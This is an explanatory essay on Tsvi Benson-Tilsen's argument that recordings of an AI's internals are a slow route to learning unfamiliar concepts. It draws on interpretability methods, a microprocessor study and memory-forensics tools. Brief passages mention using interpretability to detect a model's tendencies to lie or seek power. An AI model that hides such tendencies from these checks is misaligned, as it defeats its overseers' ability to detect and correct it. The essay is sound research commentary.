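# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's doubts that interpretability can read unfamiliar concepts from an AI's internals

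## What would it mean to read an AI's concepts from its internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Anyone who runs a network on their own machine can print out all of those numbers, so the hard part is working out what they mean. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, argues that if an AI someday thinks with ideas that no human has, studying a complete record of its internal activity is a poor way for humans to acquire those ideas. The argument appears mainly in a 2024 dialogue that Benson-Tilsen called a koan (a Zen teaching riddle), in which an investigator tries to work out what an alien computer is doing from the contents of its memory.

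### Numbers, features and labels

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed; a large language model has billions of them. The network computes activations as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers can see all of these numbers but "just don't know what any of it means."

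The activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. They look for meaningful directions in that space. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers treat as standing for one property or idea. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the field's jargon, gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher makes the network process cats in various contexts, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is the cat direction. To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the cat direction and adds up the results. A text that produced (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) would score 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, and one that produced (0.1, 0.9, 0) would score 0.08, so the first is more likely to be about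 cats.

This tool is called a linear probe. Researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples with and without the property, so that it picks out cats and not text in general. In the same interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective.

A probe needs someone to think of cats first. Sparse autoencoders came in because researchers also wanted to find features that nobody had thought to look for, and single neurons turned out to be a bad place to look. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), recounts that his company, Anthropic, found a few neurons in language models with a clear meaning, while the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. His explanation is that a network can express more concepts than it has neurons if it overlays them. A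 sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlay. It rewrites each list of activations *a* as a sum:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction in a learned dictionary, which may have millions of entries, and each *f* is the strength of that entry for the current input. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild *a* accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, without specifying the ideas in advance.

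For each feature, the autoencoder supplies only a direction and, for each passage of text, a strength. The label is added afterwards. A researcher collects the passages where the strength is highest and looks for what they have in common. If one is about punk and another about protest songs, the researcher might label the feature "genres of music that express discontent", one of Amodei's examples. The researcher can then turn the feature up and see what the model writes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. That is too many for people to label, so another AI writes the descriptions. Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more.

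Whoever labels a feature uses words they already know. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, warn that labellers may project human concepts onto what they see. If the passages that activate a feature most strongly share a property that the labeller has no concept of, the labeller will probably choose the nearest familiar phrase or fail to find a label.

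### Detecting, describing and learning

"Reading an AI's concepts" can therefore mean quite different jobs, depending on what the investigator knows at the start.

The easiest meaning to state is detection, in which a researcher already has a concept, such as deception, and wants to know when the network's activations reflect it. Researchers use probes for this. In description, the researcher has a feature of unknown meaning and looks for words that fit it. Researchers at Anthropic did not need to have discontented music in mind before they found the feature, but anyone who knows what music, genres and discontent are can understand the label at once. The researcher learns something about the network but gains few new concepts.

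Learning is harder because the network uses a novel concept, one that the investigator does not have and cannot easily build from ideas they already have. A label will not help until someone has acquired the idea it names.

Sharkey and colleagues separate reverse engineering, which starts from the parts of a network and investigates what they do, from research that starts from known concepts and looks for the matching parts. Splitting reverse engineering further into description and learning is an inference from the koan, but the koan makes little sense without that split. The koan concerns only learning, because Benson-Tilsen stipulates that a human could understand the data structure in the alien computer but that no human knows it or anything much like it.

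This narrows the doubt a good deal. A working lie detector for language models would not refute it, since the people who built the detector knew what a lie was. Equally, the koan gives no reason to think that such a detector must fail. (Benson-Tilsen has a separate worry about detection, set out in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022): a mind may contain a second structure that does some of the same work as the concept under watch.)

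### "The stuff is all there"

Benson-Tilsen wrote in an online comment that much of the motivation for mechanistic interpretability comes from the thought that "the stuff is all there, perfectly accessible programmatically", and that people only have to learn to read it. Benson-Tilsen uses the koan to challenge this intuition and calls it "deeply flawed".

Benson-Tilsen rejects the step from "everything is in the numbers" to "studying the numbers is a good way to get the ideas". Benson-Tilsen still grants that a full record of the hardware in some sense leaves nothing out, and one version of the puzzle gives the investigator a computer's entire memory and its processor.

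Nanda compares interpretability favorably with neuroscience. Interpretability researchers routinely record every neuron in a model and rerun the model under identical conditions with one thing changed, neither of which neuroscientists can do with a human brain. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, researchers ask it about Jordan's sport and then about Babe Ruth's, and copy the activations of one chunk of the network from the Jordan run into the Ruth run. If the answer changes to basketball, that chunk carries the fact. Nanda calls this access an enormous advantage and adds, "We just need to learn how to use it."

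That is close to the intuition Benson-Tilsen describes, but not identical. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda also conceded that what training produces may be too complex for anyone ever to understand fully, and he spoke of using the numbers, which is a weaker claim than being able to read them. The basketball experiment also located something familiar, since the experimenters knew what a sport was, and who played which, before they examined the network.

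### Four ways for an idea to be new

Benson-Tilsen came to the question from theoretical work on AI. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, Benson-Tilsen graduated in mathematics, joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2017 and worked on the foundations of rational agency. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. On the funding site Manifund, Benson-Tilsen now lists "human intelligence enhancement" as an occupation and AI alignment as a former one.

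The koan followed several essays from 2022 and 2023 on how minds gain new ideas. One, from January 2023, classifies novelty by how it relates to the mind that acquires it. Its terms are hard to follow, but each comes with an example from programming.

*Endosystemic* novelty fits with the existing parts of a mind in the way those parts already fit with each other. An example is adding a function, a named piece of code that does one job, to a program full of functions. *Diasystemic* novelty consists of many coordinated changes throughout the mind that together form something coherent. For example, a programmer might refactor, or reorganise, a whole program from an object-oriented style, which bundles data with the operations on it, into a functional style, which builds everything from functions that turn inputs into outputs. This is diasystemic novelty if it brings out structure that the old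 version hid.

*Parasystemic* novelty is closely connected within some subsystem but only loosely connected to everything else, like a library, a package of code that a program uses for a particular purpose. *Ectosystemic* novelty is barely integrated into the mind, as when a program sends a request to an outside system and gets back an answer with no trace of how that system produced it.

Benson-Tilsen offers these as overlapping regions and not strict categories, and thinks that a "new idea" in the everyday sense is usually endosystemic.

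A week later, in *The voyage of novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen applied the terms to AI. People want advanced AI because they want it to understand things that nobody yet understands. To do that, it would have to gain ideas, and perhaps whole ways of thinking, that are new to humanity. These would be ectosystemic for humans "unless we follow along", and humans would get the answers without the understanding. No human understands exactly why AlphaZero, a game-playing program, makes a given chess move, but Benson-Tilsen regards it as manageable because it only plays a narrow kind of game, whereas science isn't limited in that way. A human who comes to understand a new idea deeply can, however, comprehend another mind's version of it, so it matters a great deal whether humans can follow along. The koan can be read as an attempt to say how they would do so. Benson-Tilsen describes *The voyage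 of novelty* as closer to research notes than to exposition and warns that terms may change from one essay to the next, so the scheme shouldn't be given too much weight.

The definition of diasystemic novelty suggests why a list of features might fail to capture some ideas. Benson-Tilsen has complained in comments that empirical work on the concepts inside AI systems does not try to handle this kind of novelty, but the reason given here is inferred from the definitions. Adding a function to a program adds one line to its list of functions. Rewriting the program in functional style changes nearly every line of that list, but no line names the style. A programmer who knows the style will recognise it, but one who doesn't will see many small edits.

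Benson-Tilsen compares endosystemic novelty to a movement along one axis of a space, and diasystemic novelty to a movement a little way along many axes at once. In a space with 10,000 perpendicular axes, a movement of length 1 spread evenly across them is only 0.01 along each (10,000 × 0.01² = 1). Someone checking the axes one at a time could easily mistake that for noise.

A decent reply is that a sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, so it could give the diagonal its own entry if the change shows up as one direction in the activations. But somebody would still have to label the entry. In another comment, Benson-Tilsen imagined a mind that plays gambling games and predicts simple physical systems but has no explicit notion of Bayesian reasoning, the practice of revising degrees of belief by the rules of probability. The interpreter has to notice that Bayesian reasoning is increasing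 in many places at once. Benson-Tilsen calls even this "easy mode" if the interpreter already understands Bayesian reasoning.

Some interpretability researchers also object to lists of features. Sharkey and colleagues complain that current methods deliver a "bag of features" without showing how the features relate to one another. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that most concepts in the vision models it studied take up several dimensions, so a single direction captures only part of each. It proposes a dictionary of small subspaces instead of single directions, which captures more of each concept but is still a list.

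Concepts may also lack clear boundaries. Benson-Tilsen once proposed testing a language model's creativity by removing everything related to angular momentum from its training text and seeing whether it came up with the idea. On reflection, the test seemed badly specified, because it was unclear whether to remove the cross product too. This operation on vectors now appears in the usual definition of angular momentum, but people had worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone developed the operation. Benson-Tilsen concluded that novel concepts are "big things", whose material, functioning and history are "smeared out". If that is right, a correct label on a correct direction could still capture only a small part of the concept.

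### What the field says it wants

Leading interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, among much else, and he says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nanda once hoped for full reverse engineering and now thinks that vision is probably dead, at least in the time available. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it can check on proxy tasks, and Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, thinks the reports of that vision's death are "greatly exaggerated"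 and still aims to fully understand how neural networks work. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes one route, training models with far fewer connections so that their mechanisms are easier to follow. The company calls this "a very ambitious bet" and so far has small, understandable circuits for simple behaviours. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* sets out the aim of understanding how representations form, surfacing problems and tracing them to their causes. Much of this needs only detection and description, because a researcher looking for deception already knows what deception is. Gao's goal is the one that, taken literally, would require researchers to learn any concept that a network has and humans lack.

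## Why would a full record of a computer's memory not reveal an unfamiliar data structure?

Benson-Tilsen wrote the koan as a conversation between Red and Blue. Red doubts that recordings of a brain are a good source of new concepts about minds, a position Benson-Tilsen defended in the comments. Blue thinks science should work on brains just as it works on everything else. They argue mostly about computers.

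### Memory without a screen

Red asks Blue to imagine learning how operating systems work from a computer with no screen or keyboard and a hard drive that Blue can't read. An operating system shares a machine's memory, processor time and devices among its programs. Blue gets only noisy, intermittent readings from a random, changing selection of locations in RAM, which holds the data a computer is using. Red expects that someone looking for patterns in those readings would find it very hard to arrive at ideas like switching the processor between several programs. Red then lets Blue see all of the RAM and the processor too, to make the case more like mechanistic interpretability. Blue agrees that it seems hard.

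Because operating systems are big and complicated, Red switches to a program that uses a hash table, a common way to store items for quick retrieval. The investigator has never heard of hash tables. Blue suggests finding correlations between memory locations and using them to work out what causes what. Red says this is a solid idea in general but doesn't suit this case well.

Blue knows about hash tables, though, and it is hard to imagine not knowing something. So Red introduces a friend, Green, who doesn't know about them or anything similar, and asks what advice would help. Blue can't explain hash tables to Green or send Green to an expert, because the advice also has to work on an alien computer whose data structure no human knows. Blue suggests simulating various algorithms to see whether any produce similar data, comparing the memory with that of processes Green already understands,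 and matching it against the current on the wires going in and out. Red thinks these are all ways of trying to get the idea out of the data.

Red grants early on that studying a brain this way would work "in the very long run", so the dispute is about speed. Benson-Tilsen gave rough timescales in a comment about a related case, studying grammar to learn how minds work. By "not a good way", he meant that the approach would not rank near the top of a portfolio aimed at solving the problem in 30 years, though it might if the aim were to solve it in 300.

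### One structure, many traces

A small example shows what Green is up against. Suppose a hash table has 8 slots, numbered 0 to 7, and a program wants to store items under the keys 12, 21 and 5. It works out a slot for each key with a formula:

slot = ((*s* × key) mod 31) mod 8

"Mod" means the remainder after division, and *s* is a seed, a number the program picks when it starts. With *s* = 3, key 12 gives 36, which leaves 5 when divided by 31, so the item goes in slot 5. Key 21 gives 63, which leaves 1 when divided by 31, and key 5 gives 15, which leaves 7 when divided by 8, so their items go in slots 1 and 7. To find the item for key 21 again, the program repeats the calculation and checks only slot 1. This saves a lot of work when there are many more items, such as a million.

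If the program restarts with *s* = 6, the same keys go to slots 2, 2 and 6. Programmers call it a collision when two keys go to the same slot. A common remedy is to have slot 2 hold the address of a short list containing both items. When a table gets crowded, the program typically moves everything to a bigger one and changes the last step of the formula to match.

| Table | Key 12 | Key 21 | Key 5 |
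|---|---|---|---|
| 8 slots, seed 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 slots, seed 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 slots, seed 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 slots, seed 6 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

Red mentions several sources of this variation: different data collide differently, tables built at different times sit in different regions of RAM, and in some languages, such as Python, the seed can change between runs, so even identical data end up in different places. Green might discover that slot 5 always holds the item for key 12, then find that this is no longer true after a restart. The rows of the table share a procedure, which is to calculate a place from the key, look there, and have a plan for collisions. Green could look at any one snapshot of the slots without seeing that procedure.

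Red's stronger version, in which the investigator also has access to the processor, ought to help more than the dialogue suggests. Green could watch the same multiplication and division happen before every lookup, whatever the seed. Green would then have to work out why anyone would divide by 31 before storing something.

Blue asks whether Red is just describing a really hard science problem. One commenter wrote that it might be a "maximally hard" one, perhaps too hard for existing science, because hash functions, the formulas that turn keys into slots, are designed to be as hard as possible to reverse. Benson-Tilsen answered that the overall pattern should still be a clue to someone who knows what to look for, since the collisions are visible and so is the table's growth. The koan could also use an algorithm with no especially obscured parts.

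The reply seems right. The commenter's description fits cryptographic hash functions better than the ones in everyday hash tables, and the formula above is easy to reverse up to its last step, because every key from 0 to 30 leaves a different remainder. But if an expert can spot the table despite the scrambling, the reply also concedes that the scrambling is not the main obstacle, and the argument rests on the concept that Green lacks.

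### Why good ideas look bad at first

An investigator who follows the advice to get the idea from the data proposes an idea, checks whether it improves predictions about the RAM, and drops it if it doesn't. Red thinks that insisting on a quick improvement leaves the truer ideas "much farther away in the search order".

In the example above, suppose Green has the central insight, that the program calculates where to put each item from its key, and tries the simplest formula available, key mod 8. The formula predicts slots 4, 5 and 5, but with seed 3 the real slots are 5, 1 and 7, so all three predictions are wrong. A trivial rule, that each location will hold the same thing a moment from now, is right nearly all the time. Keeping only what is useful this week would lead Green to keep the trivial rule and discard the insight.

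Green could keep the insight and try fifty more formulas, and Red would accept that. The objection is to judging every idea by its short-term effect on predictions. It counts against a strict kind of data-driven search, and it is unclear how many scientists are that strict.

Red contrasts Green with Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who explored electricity and magnetism by experiment. Faraday worked "pretty close to the guts" of the phenomenon. He could try magnets and currents in many arrangements and map the lines of force, so a rough idea about those lines could prove its worth quickly. Much of what Green sees comes from seeds, addresses and whatever data the program happens to be storing. Red also brings up the planet Mercury, whose orbit Newton's theory gets slightly wrong. General relativity explains the discrepancy, and the explanation helps to persuade people that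 the theory is correct, but Red doesn't think that studying Mercury's orbit is a good way to come up with general relativity. (Red's own suggestion for Green is to go away and program a computer to do something useful.)

### When a good predictor isn't enough

Suppose Green trains a program to predict the next state of the RAM from the current one, and it works. Red says Green still doesn't understand the computer, and lists some things that a person who understood it could do. Such a person could rebuild the hash table from scratch without the recordings. They could use the idea elsewhere, for example by inventing a data structure for another purpose, or by recognising a hash table so different that the trained program fails on it. They could also explain the idea to someone else in a few paragraphs, and that person could then predict what the memory will do.

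A predictor that has memorised the first row of the table above will fail on the second. A better one might capture the rule and work for any seed, but the rule would then be somewhere in its parameters, and Green would have a second system to decipher. Red makes a similar point about a pocket calculator. A sufficiently detailed physics simulation would predict what the calculator displays, and the person who wrote the simulation would not need to understand addition beyond what writing the code requires.

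### A games chip studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out something close to Red's experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and the experimenter can inspect or alter any part of it.

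So Jonas and Kording started with a perfect predictor of the chip, a simulation that anyone can run without knowing how a processor works. They wanted their methods to produce the engineer's account, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the adder, which sums them.

Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Neuroscientists study damaged brain areas in a similar way. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200 and stopped only one in 186. The transistors in the last group carry out simple functions, such as parts of an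 addition, that one game happened to need during start-up and another didn't. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

Other methods went wrong in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five given as examples was directly involved in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip got some connections right but missed an obvious one. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into types that partly matched their functions, such as storing data, but fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

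The most relevant result for the koan came from a method, distantly related to the sparse autoencoder, that rewrites the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six patterns. Two of the patterns followed the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and a third followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. This was a real success, but the researchers could identify these patterns only by comparing all six with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

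Near the end of the paper, Jonas and Kording suggest what would have helped, starting with better theories. If they had known that the chip contained adders, they write, "we could have searched for them." They did know, but were imagining researchers who didn't. Their point is almost exactly Red's, though they were thinking about brains and made it seven years before the koan.

Jonas and Kording also say that disabling transistors would have revealed much more if they had controlled what code the chip was running. The commenter who brought up hash functions similarly suggested making the alien computer perform simple mathematical operations and looking for matching patterns. Benson-Tilsen called this an interesting strategy but a bad one, roughly like studying how people parse sentences to understand the core of how minds work. Jonas and Kording are right about the chip, since the adder would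 be much easier to find if the chip did nothing but add, though the experimenter would still need to know about addition to set this up.

The study doesn't prove that recordings can't teach a new concept. The researchers ran off-the-shelf methods on the start-up of three games and judged the output. They didn't have someone unfamiliar with adders spend a year on the problem. They blame current approaches for the failure and don't think the chip is beyond neuroscientists' understanding. They could tell that they had failed because they knew what a good answer looked like. By contrast, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that researchers who study brains rarely discuss explicitly what they are aiming for.

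Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, studied the same chip with a stronger method. They perturbed transistors one by one and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network on pairs of transistors from one half of the chip, labeled by whether one affected the other. They tested it on pairs from the other half, using only recordings made without perturbing any transistors. On a score where 1 is perfect, the network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, against 0.13 for the best standard methods. It did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which were not in its training data.

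The network therefore generalises to new parts of the chip and new games, which it could not do by memorisation alone. But it produces a list of which transistors affect which, and a person would still have to find the adder in that list. Wang and Kording explained why transistor 452 influenced so many others by pointing out that it acts on a wire to the clock register, a part they already had a name for.

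### Data structures in real memory

Like Green, security researchers often have to make sense of a copy of a computer's memory without the program's source code. Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues built a tool called Laika that looks for data structures in such a copy without any description of the program (*Digging For Data Structures*, 2008).

Laika first searches for pointers, which are numbers that look like the address of another place in memory. If something points to a location, an object probably starts there and ends before the next object begins. Laika then replaces the contents of each object with rough types: address, zero, text or other data. An entry in a list of names might become "address, address, text". Finally, it groups objects with similar sequences, using a statistical rule that favours a good fit and fewer groups.

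Across seven programs, an average of 68% of the pairs of objects that Laika grouped together had the same type, and Laika grouped together an average of 65% of all pairs that had the same type. These figures rose to 80% and 70% when the researchers also gave Laika the objects' sizes and locations. The memory was messy, with objects in use taking up only about 45% of the area that Laika searched and only 30% of objects containing a pointer.

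Laika recovers structures that nobody described to it, but it is weaker evidence against Red than it first appears, because it relies on its designers' knowledge of how people write programs. They assumed that a program makes many copies of a few templates, that objects of one type have the same length, and that pointers usually lead to the start of an object. They write that Laika "exploits the common humanity of programmers", which an alien computer would lack. Even some human-written software breaks these assumptions. Some software for the X Window graphics system attaches lists of varying length to its objects, which hurt Laika's results.

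Laika also doesn't label its groups with names or purposes. Cozzie and colleagues diagrammed which groups point to which and noted that a single loop from a group to itself denotes a linked list, a chain of items in which each holds the address of the next. A reader who knows about linked lists can immediately recognize one from the loop.

Laika could still recognise three families of malicious software by comparing their data structures with those of known samples, and it made no mistakes on the test samples. It could do this even when it got some of the structures wrong, and nobody had to know what any of them were for.

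Later tools used richer recordings or stricter rules. In *Howard* (2011), Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos judged Laika too imprecise for reverse engineering and presented a tool that watches how a running program uses its memory. If the program accesses a piece of memory the way programs access an array (a row of items of the same kind), the tool labels it an array. This supports the hunch that Green would gain from watching the processor, although the tool's designers already knew what an array was. *Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android* (2025), in a survey of the field, describes a more recent system called DeepMem, which trains a neural network to detect objects belonging to the kernel, the core of an operating system.

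In everyday investigations, analysts mostly avoid Green's problem by looking up how the data is laid out. Volatility, a widely used tool, relies on a description of the exact kernel that was running. On Android phones, according to *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* (2026), even minor changes to a kernel's configuration alter the memory layout enough to make a generic description useless. The same kind of data can therefore leave different traces in memory, as it did with the hash table, even when no hashing is involved.

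Oliveri, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2023), in *An OS-agnostic Approach to Memory Forensics*, tried to do without such descriptions. Their tool, Fossil, looks for a few familiar shapes. For example, each item in a doubly linked list holds the addresses of the next and previous items, so Fossil searches for chains of pointers that run through the same items in opposite directions, which rarely happens by chance. In tests on 14 operating systems, an analyst who knew the names of two running programs could use Fossil to narrow the search for the full list to at most six candidates on every system. Without such clues, Fossil ranked everything it found, and over 81% of the structures that mattered were in the top 20.

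That is a strong result from a single copy of memory and an unknown operating system, and a reason for caution about calling such records unreadable. But the analyst already knows that operating systems keep a list of running programs, and Fossil finds this machine's list.

Oliveri and colleagues left hash tables out of Fossil's search because few forensic tasks need them. Fossil still found one in ToaruOS, a hobbyist system that uses it to keep track of add-ons to its kernel, but only because the programmers had built the table out of a linked list, which Fossil does look for. An analyst who knows about hash tables could work out that the list was part of one, but Green would have no particular reason to suspect that it was anything more than a list.

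## If the recordings do not supply the concept, what would?

Red advises Green to leave the mystery computer alone for a while and build something with an ordinary one. Red leads Blue to this answer with the seemingly useless hint that Blue never works out what the alien computer is doing, but that people in the year 3000 will call its algorithm "J-trees".

Blue eventually notices that a human name means humans came up with the structure by themselves, and at first plans to wait until somebody does. Red then asks why humans would ever invent J-trees, since little outside computing resembles such structures. For hash tables, the closest things Red can think of are an alphabetical index, which helps people look things up, and drawing lots, which spreads things evenly among groups. People must therefore have come to J-trees by working with computers, which Green can start doing today.

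### How much to give away

Red's advice has to work for J-trees as well as for hash tables. "Do hard things" meets that requirement but barely narrows the search. Blue suggests a much more specific task, in which Green runs a slow calculation on a long list full of duplicates without ever repeating work. Green would need a quick way to check whether an item had come up before, which a hash table provides, so this advice nearly gives the answer away. Red prefers advice of intermediate specificity, which is to program a computer to be very useful to a large business or a frontier scientific project.

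Red thinks of advice as supplying bits of information. One bit halves the possibilities, so a little over three bits cut them to a tenth. If a search would take 100 years, the first tenfold cut saves 90 years and the next saves only 9, so Red thinks the first few bits matter most. The bits also have to be good, and judging every idea by its quick effect on predictions supplies many of the wrong ones. A practical project, by contrast, leaves Green free to think of anything that helps.

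Mathematicians often work in this roundabout way. Blue gives the example of Poincaré's conjecture, a problem about spheres, which they solved partly with ideas from the study of vector fields.

Blue also points out a loophole. Green could use an automated search, such as gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to find a program that works. The program might contain a hash table without Green knowing it. Red accepts this and says the advice assumes that Green has the taste to want more than a working program. The loophole is bigger than it looks in the dialogue, because companies build language models this way. They wanted useful computers and got them by automated search, without learning most of what the networks do inside. The advice works for someone who writes the program by hand, or who at least insists on understanding it.

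### Getting in without opening the box

Benson-Tilsen thinks there are ways to understand an AI's mind besides studying its behaviour, parameters and activations. For example, someone who learns to add for everyday reasons comes to understand much of what happens inside a pocket calculator without opening one. Scientists who have had little or no contact can also find that they understand each other, because they have been investigating the same thing.

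This depends on knowing what to work on. Green is given one large clue, that the object is a computer. When a commenter asked how anyone could be sure of that, Benson-Tilsen answered that a screen with a useful working interface would be convincing enough. An AI's novel concept may not come with such a clue. If a network that predicts protein shapes uses a concept that biologists lack, the corresponding advice would be to work on proteins. If a general-purpose language model has a feature that nobody can label, it isn't obvious what work would lead a human to the same concept. Recordings might help here after all, since they show when the model uses the feature and therefore which problems to try.

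Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to understand the core structure of minds. For minds, the equivalent of programming a computer is to think well, observe oneself thinking, change how one thinks, and work out principles from the results. These principles should explain what determines a person's values and how people keep caring about things when their picture of the world changes. They should also hold for an advanced AI.

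Blue says this sounds like mindfulness. Red answers that it involves a lot of intervention. Much about human minds is fixed, and people rarely notice what never varies, so they have to work to see it. Red compares this to car parts, which make more sense after someone has replaced them with something similar.

Red gives an example from philosophy, the claim that space is necessarily infinite. This is worthless as physics, because space could curve so that a rocket flying straight ahead eventually returned to its starting point. But people who know this still tend to picture the curved universe inside a larger, infinite space, which is a fact about how they think. Red's tentative explanation is that people extend their sense of the space around their bodies without limit, much as they go from counting to the idea of all the numbers. A commenter doubted that such reflection could lead anyone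 to the precise mathematics of curved spaces. Benson-Tilsen conjectured that reflection is the fastest way to take the first steps.

### Can people trust what they see in themselves?

Programmers usually discover their misunderstandings when a program crashes or runs slowly, but a wrong theory of one's own thinking could survive for years. The commenter faul_sname asked Benson-Tilsen how to get feedback from reality on such a theory. Benson-Tilsen's answer was to look at minds and think about them. In Benson-Tilsen's view, only humans currently have minds, language models do not, and introspection gives the best access to human minds.

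faul_sname replied that "my brain is a dirty lying liar". Benson-Tilsen said that this makes introspection hard but that it still provides feedback. Benson-Tilsen also meant something close to rigorous philosophical argument, so anyone who thinks that such argument works could start there. faul_sname had little hope for that either, but was glad for a few people to try.

The reply only partly answers the objection. Other people can check an argument, but its premises about how thinking works would still come from someone's introspection, with whatever errors that involves.

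Benson-Tilsen predicted how introspection and interpretability might work together if researchers had a real artificial mind to study. The researchers would make some easy discoveries and then get stuck. The methods that got them further would increasingly involve noticing something new about their own thinking and then looking for it in the machine. Benson-Tilsen expected even this to stop working once the machine developed ideas that were new to humanity.

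### Physics as an alien computer

Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes about physics and neural networks, thought the koan was a great piece but agreed with only about half of it. Vaintrob answered with a parallel parable in which the alien computer is physics, and humanity has already reverse-engineered it. Waves, particles, space and time all turned out to be very different from what people had expected. Physicists discovered this through experiment and deep thought, and in Vaintrob's view experiment contributed more.

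Vaintrob's main example is quantum mechanics. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts. For the next 25 years, physicists used a patchwork of rules about which orbits were allowed. The rules more or less fitted the measurements, though everyone admitted they made no sense. Then Werner Heisenberg turned a table of numbers from this patchwork into a matrix, a grid with its own arithmetic, and found a better explanation for many of the results. Vaintrob calls this version of the story somewhat cartoonish. Vaintrob adds that the order of discovery matters surprisingly little, because physicists can start from relativity or quantum mechanics, and from waves or particles, and still reach the same theory.

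This history is a good answer to Red's worry that people who judge ideas by their predictions will throw away the best ones. Physicists kept a bad theory because it predicted a little, and it led them to a good one. The process took 25 years, within the 30 that Benson-Tilsen allows. But Heisenberg's step used matrices, which mathematicians had developed without thinking about atoms, so the data didn't supply every idea.

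One commenter attributed the success of physics to practically unlimited data and easy tests, which let people recover from almost any wrong starting point. Vaintrob thought that neural networks have even more of both, but conceded that they are messier and less suited to elegant mathematics, and that some goals of understanding them are complex. Another commenter thought the important difference was compositionality, meaning that understanding the parts of a system is enough to understand the whole. Physics is highly compositional, biology less so. For example, scientists understand single neurons well but not groups of neurons.

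Standard methods failed on the video game chip despite perfect recordings, which suggests that easily collected data isn't enough. But those methods hadn't gone through anything like the decades of revision that physicists gave their models of the atom, so their failure doesn't refute Vaintrob.

### Finches, sweaters and streetlights

Benson-Tilsen argues for introspection and distrusts data that is easy to get. *Streetlighting* means studying what is easy to observe instead of what one needs to understand, like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Benson-Tilsen calls it a very good way to make scientific progress, and maybe the only one known to work, but too slow, and therefore distinguishes a 30-year plan from a 300-year one.

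Benson-Tilsen is suspicious of all "legible" phenomena, meaning those that readily relate to many familiar things. If the core of something is alien to the investigator, its familiar effects are probably some distance from it and mixed with many other things. For example, bytecode, the low-level instructions a computer makes from a Python program, reflects the ideas in the program, but much of its structure comes from the conversion. Benson-Tilsen thinks grammar reflects thought in the same indirect way.

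A commenter, apparently the researcher Steven Byrnes, whose neuroscience Red praises in the koan, had found linguistics a useful source of ideas about the mind. Byrnes agreed that it is far easier to go from a theory to the facts than from the facts to a theory. Any competent biologist can use evolution to explain finches' beaks, but it took Charles Darwin to get from the beaks to evolution. Byrnes had spent a day on schizophrenia in 2021 and made no progress, but tried again a year later with a better theory of the brain and found that schizophrenia fitted the theory and helped improve it.

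But Byrnes didn't see why legible facts should be worse than others. The naturalists before Darwin had the wrong explanations, but they gave him concepts such as species and life cycles. Without these, he would have had to start from a mass of individual birds. Similarly, someone starting on a theory of motivation should keep in mind that a person who feels cold may go upstairs for a sweater.

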